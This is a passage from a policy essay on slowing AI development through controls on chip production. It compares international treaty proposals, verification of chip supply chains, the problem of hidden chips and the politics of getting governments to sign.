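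The results depend just as much on the assumed risks. In the main example, racing carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but the scenario behind the model implies 80 percent. At 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first be too frightened of a race to resume its own research, so threatening to do so would not deter cheating. The agreement would hold only from month 6.1, once safety research had made a race less deadly, to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once. A negotiator could reasonably conclude that slower chip growth gives an agreement more time and that cheap monitoring gives it more still, but the figure of month 18.9 depends too heavily on the assumptions to plan around.

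### The jump when a limit ends

Critics of a pause worry that chips and ideas would accumulate while it lasted, creating a surplus often called an *overhang*, and that AI would advance rapidly as soon as the limit was lifted, perhaps faster than anyone could manage safely.

The next table uses Gan's equation to estimate how large the jump from chips could be. It assumes that research stops for 24 months while one of the limits from the earlier example applies to chips. Research then resumes at full speed, and compute goes back to doubling every six months. Only the first row is Gan's own result.

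| Chip output during the pause | Compute at restart | Months from restart to the end of the 18-month path |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 16 | 6.5 |
| Frozen | 3.8 | 11.5 |
| Halved | 2.4 | 13.5 |
| Stopped | 1 | 18 |

With no limit on chips, a two-year pause in research delays the end by only about a year, and the dangerous part passes nearly three times as fast. Stopping chip production removes this speed-up completely. This may be the best argument for adding a chip limit to a pause, even for someone who doubts that chip limits do much alone.

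The jump could still be large if chipmakers prepared for it. Memory makers could restart HBM production within about half a year, and companies might build fabs and data centres during the limit. An agreement could counter this by letting output rise in steps, but only if the parties still trusted one another at the end, when each would have the most to gain from moving first.

A second reply is that the pause is worth having despite the jump, because researchers would use the time to make AI safer. In Gan's simulations, which include the chips that pile up, the chance of catastrophe still falls from 80 percent in a race to 27 percent after a 12-month joint pause and 7 percent after 24 months. But Gan assumes that safety lessons learned on paused models carry over to much stronger ones, and that the danger ends once the first country reaches the finish. If the second country's programme stays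 dangerous until it gets there too, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

Neither reply accounts for better algorithms. If chip production stopped, researchers could keep improving algorithms on the chips they had, and on the estimate above they might make those chips three to five times as effective in two years. If a pause banned training stronger models but not the search for better methods, developers could apply all the methods found during the pause on the day it ended. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict the research itself or monitor what existing chips are running.

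## Proposals for an agreed slowdown through chip production

The most detailed proposals for restraining AI would use the chip supply chain mainly to track new AI chips. They would cut production only if tracking failed or a governing council chose to. Tracking looks feasible because so few factories make the chips, but it would not reveal chips that a state had already hidden. A draft treaty also doesn't show whether governments would sign it.

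### A treaty that tracks every new chip

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes halting progress towards *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, for decades if necessary.

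The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council running the agreement, and a technical body would organise inspections. The agreement would ban training any model with more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, its leading model of early 2025. Within 120 days, members would have to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored data centre. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

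Article VI of the draft deals with factories.

- Inspectors follow AI chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. They start where firms make the logic dies and HBM, then cover testing, packaging and assembly. The notes on the article suggest watching key inputs such as EUV machines too.
- A plant that inspectors cannot track has to stop making AI chips until the technical body approves its monitoring.
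- Members may sell AI chips to each other, normally with approval. Sales of equipment for making AI chips need the consensus of the Executive Council, even between members.
- Non-members can normally buy neither. They need authorisation even for advanced chips with other uses and the machines that make them.
- The council may cap annual production of AI chips.

Article VI gives factories no grace period, so if the technical body were not ready when the agreement took effect, production would have to stop until it was. At Nvidia's 2026 rate, each month of delay would reduce world production by about 1.9 million H100 equivalents.

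The cap comes closest to a coordinated slowdown. It is meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly, without building up capacity that a member could exploit after leaving. The draft does not specify its level. If the world has about 50 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and each lasts three to six years, replacing them takes 8 to 17 million a year. Nvidia alone is making 23 million in 2026, so a cap that allowed only for replacement would cut output by at least a quarter and perhaps two-thirds.

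Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry and then leave. Under their consensus rule, China could block ASML's deliveries to TSMC's plant in Arizona while the council consists only of the United States and China, and the Netherlands would have no vote. The draft allows the council to admit states with special leverage over AI, but each new member might bring another veto. Article VI also leaves out spare parts and servicing, although cutting these off would affect a fab much sooner than stopping deliveries of new machines.

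A 1987 missile treaty offers a precedent for monitoring factories. American and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to hide a missile. Chips are harder than missiles to recognise from outside. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to identify them by their large HBM capacity and specialised arithmetic circuits, but the memory can help identify a chip only once packaging has begun.

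The MIRI team also considered destroying existing chips and closing the supply chain. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the supply chain, instead of already having chips to use. They chose the milder version to keep the benefits of today's AI. If tracking proved impossible, they would consider banning all new AI chips. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that factories had closed or were making something else.

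### The Compute Pause Button and Plan A

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines three kinds of control. The first would be built into the chip, which might not work without a current licence. The second would trace chips, key materials and buyers. The third would be legal, including export controls and production quotas. The paper compares the system to taxation, where the law sets the rates, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check for evasion afterwards.

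Ansari objects that proposals like this depend on technology that is not yet reliable enough, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed. This is a serious problem for controls inside the chip, but a production quota needs none of this technology, since inspectors can count what leaves a factory.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the chip rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would order factories to sell only to licensed customers. They would also locate the chips already in use and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring devices would take one to two years to develop.

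Plan A doesn't cut chip production. Computing power keeps growing while both countries raise a shared limit on what models may do, until they pause in the mid-2030s with AI at about the level of the most capable people. Alexander's reasons for not waiting longer are that arms agreements tend to collapse, a hidden project would eventually succeed, and better algorithms would let smaller groups build dangerous models. Because computing power keeps growing, Plan A's five-year pause would also have to last beyond the time limit Gan describes.

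| | MIRI draft | Compute Pause Button | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on models | $10^{24}$ training operations | $10^{25}$ training operations | A rising ceiling on capability |
| New chips | Tracked to monitored data centres | Tracked and licensed | Sold only to audited data centres |
| Cuts in production | For untracked plants, or by a council cap | Possible through quotas | None |
| Intended length | As long as needed, perhaps decades | Temporary, with no set end | Until about 2040 |

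A commenter in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* prefers a version that heavily restricts chip supply but lets work on algorithms continue. The commenter thinks this could often delay AI by 15 to 30 years but gives no calculation. Gan's equation implies a delay of little more than a year if governments stopped chip production only after AI could do most of its own research, so the guess is reasonable only if the limit starts early.

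### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and the Pause Button, which Koopmanschap also worked on. Six of the eight would track chip production. Only the MIRI draft and the Pause Button would cap production or restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: bringing new chips under control, finding existing chips that are not yet controlled, and preventing misuse of chips in monitored data centres. They then ask which tasks would remain feasible as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a dangerous model.

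Control of new chips can work however few of them a dangerous model needs, because inspectors can track every chip from the factory and governments can close the factories if tracking fails. A secret factory would become practical only if simpler chips were enough to train such a model. Even then, it would be larger than the data centres that inspectors would have to find.

Existing chips are harder to find when they are kept in smaller groups. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite pictures. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

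A short calculation shows what such sites could do. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so a site with $N$ of them completes a training run of $C$ operations in

$$T = \frac{C}{10^{15} \times N} \text{ seconds}.$$

The last column uses the limit of $10^{27}$ operations in two of the other proposals.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time for $10^{24}$ operations | Time for $10^{25}$ operations | Time for $10^{27}$ operations |
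|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner hides them well | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | High, even if the owner tries to hide them | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

One container of chips could therefore be enough to exceed the MIRI limit in four months. A limit of $10^{27}$ operations would be far easier to enforce, but would allow models trained with a thousand times as much computing power.

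Better algorithms make every limit harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by threefold to 60-fold a year. The smallest site that could train a dangerous model would then shrink tenfold in about two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest.

Epoch AI used public records to trace the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million, or 5 percent, might stay unaccounted for after a closer search. Plan A estimates that 98.5 percent would be found, which would have left about 300,000 unaccounted for. Finding that many is possible because intelligence agencies can use sources that researchers can't, but nobody has tested it.

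A production limit would make hidden chips more important. A million hidden H100s would fall from 5 percent of the world's stock to less than 1 percent in two years if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year. If production stopped, they would stay at 5 percent.

Koopmanschap and Barten's favourable result for new chips covers only specialised AI processors, not gaming cards, which developers might use if they lost access to HBM. The result also depends on chip production staying concentrated in a few places for years.

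### How production could spread

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. One is a wider spread of chip production, which would be difficult to reverse. More countries could acquire advanced fabs, or engineers could find a way to make AI chips without a giant fab. Barnett thinks a new method is unlikely to arrive soon, because earlier ones took decades to mature.

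Barnett advises governments to sell chipmaking equipment only to countries that would probably accept inspections later. Barnett also advises them to encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips, so that inspectors would have fewer places to search.

The advice on renting has few obvious drawbacks. Restricting equipment is harder to get right, because China is both the main target of the restrictions and an essential member of any agreement. If the restrictions lead Chinese fabs to use more domestic tools, China will have less to lose by refusing inspectors.

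Many governments want to spread chip production across more countries, partly to protect themselves from a cut-off in supply. This does less harm to a future agreement when the new plants are in countries that would have to sign anyway. A TSMC fab in Arizona gives inspectors another site to visit but does not add another government to the talks. New mineral refineries outside China would change the bargaining more. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment urged democracies to "collectively dominate the AI value chain", with joint policies for critical minerals and other inputs they don't control. If the democracies succeeded, China would lose one of its few ways to hold them to an agreement.

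### Which governments would have to agree

| Government | What it controls | What it would lose | Would its refusal break the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most AI chip designs, design software, Micron's HBM, and the light sources for EUV machines | Its lead in AI and much of Nvidia's revenue | Yes |
| China | Most gallium and tungsten, and a growing chip industry | Cheaper computing for its economy and the growth of its chipmakers | Yes, because the United States would not stop alone |
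| South Korea | 83% of HBM revenue | Its most advanced memory business, though ordinary DRAM would replace part of the income | Yes for a limit on HBM, unless American pressure changed its mind |
| Taiwan | About 90% of advanced logic and of CoWoS packaging | Much of the demand for TSMC's best production lines | Not if HBM production had stopped |
| Netherlands | All EUV machines and nearly all immersion machines | Some future machine sales | Not for years, but it could keep a cheating fab running |
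| Japan | Nearly all EUV photoresist, and parts for China's new scanners | Relatively little, since its materials go into all kinds of chips | No, but it could help a country that broke the rules |

A limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs the fewest countries to sign: the United States, South Korea and China. If Taiwan refused to sign, TSMC could still make logic dies, but it could not turn them into leading AI chips without HBM.

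The United States could probably overcome a South Korean refusal, since US pressure has already led Samsung and SK Hynix to restrict sales to China. But South Korea would have a good claim to compensation.

The Dutch government is openly resisting the MATCH Act, so Alexander exaggerates in calling the countries that host the factories, other than the United States and China, "client states kept on very short leashes". The Dutch might accept a shared limit more readily than another American restriction on China, but they would expect a say in the rules.

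Taiwan's membership would pose a legal problem because China regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and opposes its joining treaties as a state. Article VI of the MIRI draft normally bars sales of AI chipmaking equipment outside member states, so ASML could not supply TSMC if Taiwan were not a member. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and a chip agreement could do the same. Some Taiwanese also believe that the world's need for their chips discourages a Chinese attack. They would want security guarantees before accepting an agreement that made TSMC less important.

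An agreed slowdown would need China's participation because China has its own chip factories. If every other country stopped production and China refused, it would be the only country adding AI chips, which no American government would accept. China's factories currently produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, so they would replace little of the lost supply at first. By 2030, they might be able to replace half or more of Nvidia's 2026 output.

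China would also need a way to hold the other countries to their promises, and it could use its mineral exports to do so. HBM makers would need about half a year to resume shipments, while fabs probably hold only a few months' stock of tungsten hexafluoride. If China detected a restart early and stopped exporting tungsten, it could disrupt production before many new chips appeared. Article VI does not mention minerals, but negotiators could add a clause allowing China to suspend exports if inspectors confirmed a violation. The other members might respond by stockpiling tungsten.

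### Would they sign?

The designs provide some evidence that an agreement could work if governments accepted inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study from Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that, with a serious effort, inspectors could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years. None of this shows that governments would accept inspectors, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist.

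Press and think-tank assessments from September 2026, before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, were cautious. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), despite its title, warned against ruling the two leaders out.

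Alexander thinks China might agree because it is behind and would be better off with an enforced tie. China also shares some American worries about losing control and about social disruption. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are less interested in human-level AI than in using AI throughout the economy. If so, China might fairly easily accept a limit on training the largest models, since companies could keep using existing ones. A cap on chip production would harm it more, because spreading AI through the economy takes many chips.

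China has also spent heavily to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the continuing investment at tens of billions of dollars and describes the results as uneven. Beijing would be reluctant to freeze its chip industry before it had caught up. It might ask for a limit that let Chinese production grow to an agreed share of the world total while American production fell, which Washington would find hard to accept.

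Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that either government could carry out Plan A even if it signed. China is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies, but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but less power to direct companies. Production limits would be easier for China than audits of every data centre, because it already directs its chipmakers. Foreign inspectors would still need access to SMIC and CXMT, and American officials would need new legal powers over Nvidia and Micron.

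### Objections to controlling chips

Scher and colleagues expect chip controls to do little harm to ordinary electronics, despite a common worry that the controls would spread to them. They argue that inspectors can tell AI chips from others and that members could trade non-AI chips freely. That seems right for an agreement that only tracks chips. Phone buyers might even benefit from a production cap, which would free memory and logic wafers for other products. People in non-member countries would be worse off, because their governments would need permission to import even advanced phone chips.

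Consumer devices could become a problem later. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of all phones and computers. No government could do that secretly today, but better algorithms or much larger production of consumer devices would make it easier. An agreement that lasted for decades might have to cover some of these devices.

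Other critics fear the power that such an agreement would give to those who ran it. The MIRI draft would initially let the United States and China decide which countries could buy chipmaking machines. Under Plan A, other countries would join as observers with almost no voting power. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people could control a superintelligence. This won't persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is near.

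Production controls would be much less intrusive than the rest of the MIRI draft. They would put inspectors in a few dozen factories, while the other provisions would restrict research, arrange interviews with researchers, and require the registration of clusters worth about $500,000. Anyone mainly worried about surveillance should prefer controls on production alone, even though they would miss hidden chips.

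A limit would also encourage outsiders to build a second supply chain. To counter this, the MIRI draft would let members keep making and using chips, so that joining is worthwhile. But a second supply chain might not need to match TSMC's. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that chips with a quarter of the efficiency can compete at running models wherever electricity costs less than a quarter as much. This argument leaves out the price of the chips, which is usually a much larger expense than power. Still, a state that had lost its foreign supplies would care less about cost than a company would.

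Another objection is that better algorithms could make chip limits useless. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic argues that unless governments restrict what researchers may share, researchers will probably publish a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of about seven.

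Plan A would slow work on algorithms too, but it requires AI research to be public so that neither country can hide a breakthrough. One reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that sudden advances needing little computing power have been rare. But past experience may be a poor guide now that AI systems do a growing share of the research.

### Limiting models instead of hardware

An agreement could also set the pace of AI by limiting models' capabilities. Plan A does this with a shared ceiling, and tracks chips mainly so that each country can check that the other is complying. A simpler agreement could exclude hardware.

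A capability limit would target the danger directly and spare harmless uses of AI chips. It would also require no cooperation from South Korea or Taiwan, at least while the leading developers are in the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues say they too would prefer to limit capability, but that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. They would use tests only to decide when to lower the limit on computing power.

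A test can show that a model is too capable only after the model exists. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models fit into about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's hard drive, and no one has found a way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Governments enforcing a limit on a finished model would therefore have to monitor very small clusters, which are the hardest to find.

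A cap on chip production could work together with limits on AI capabilities. The cap would slow the approach to each capability limit and give companies more time to develop safeguards, while capability tests could show when to tighten or relax the cap. Companies could start testing against shared limits immediately, but a production cap would have to wait for governments to act.
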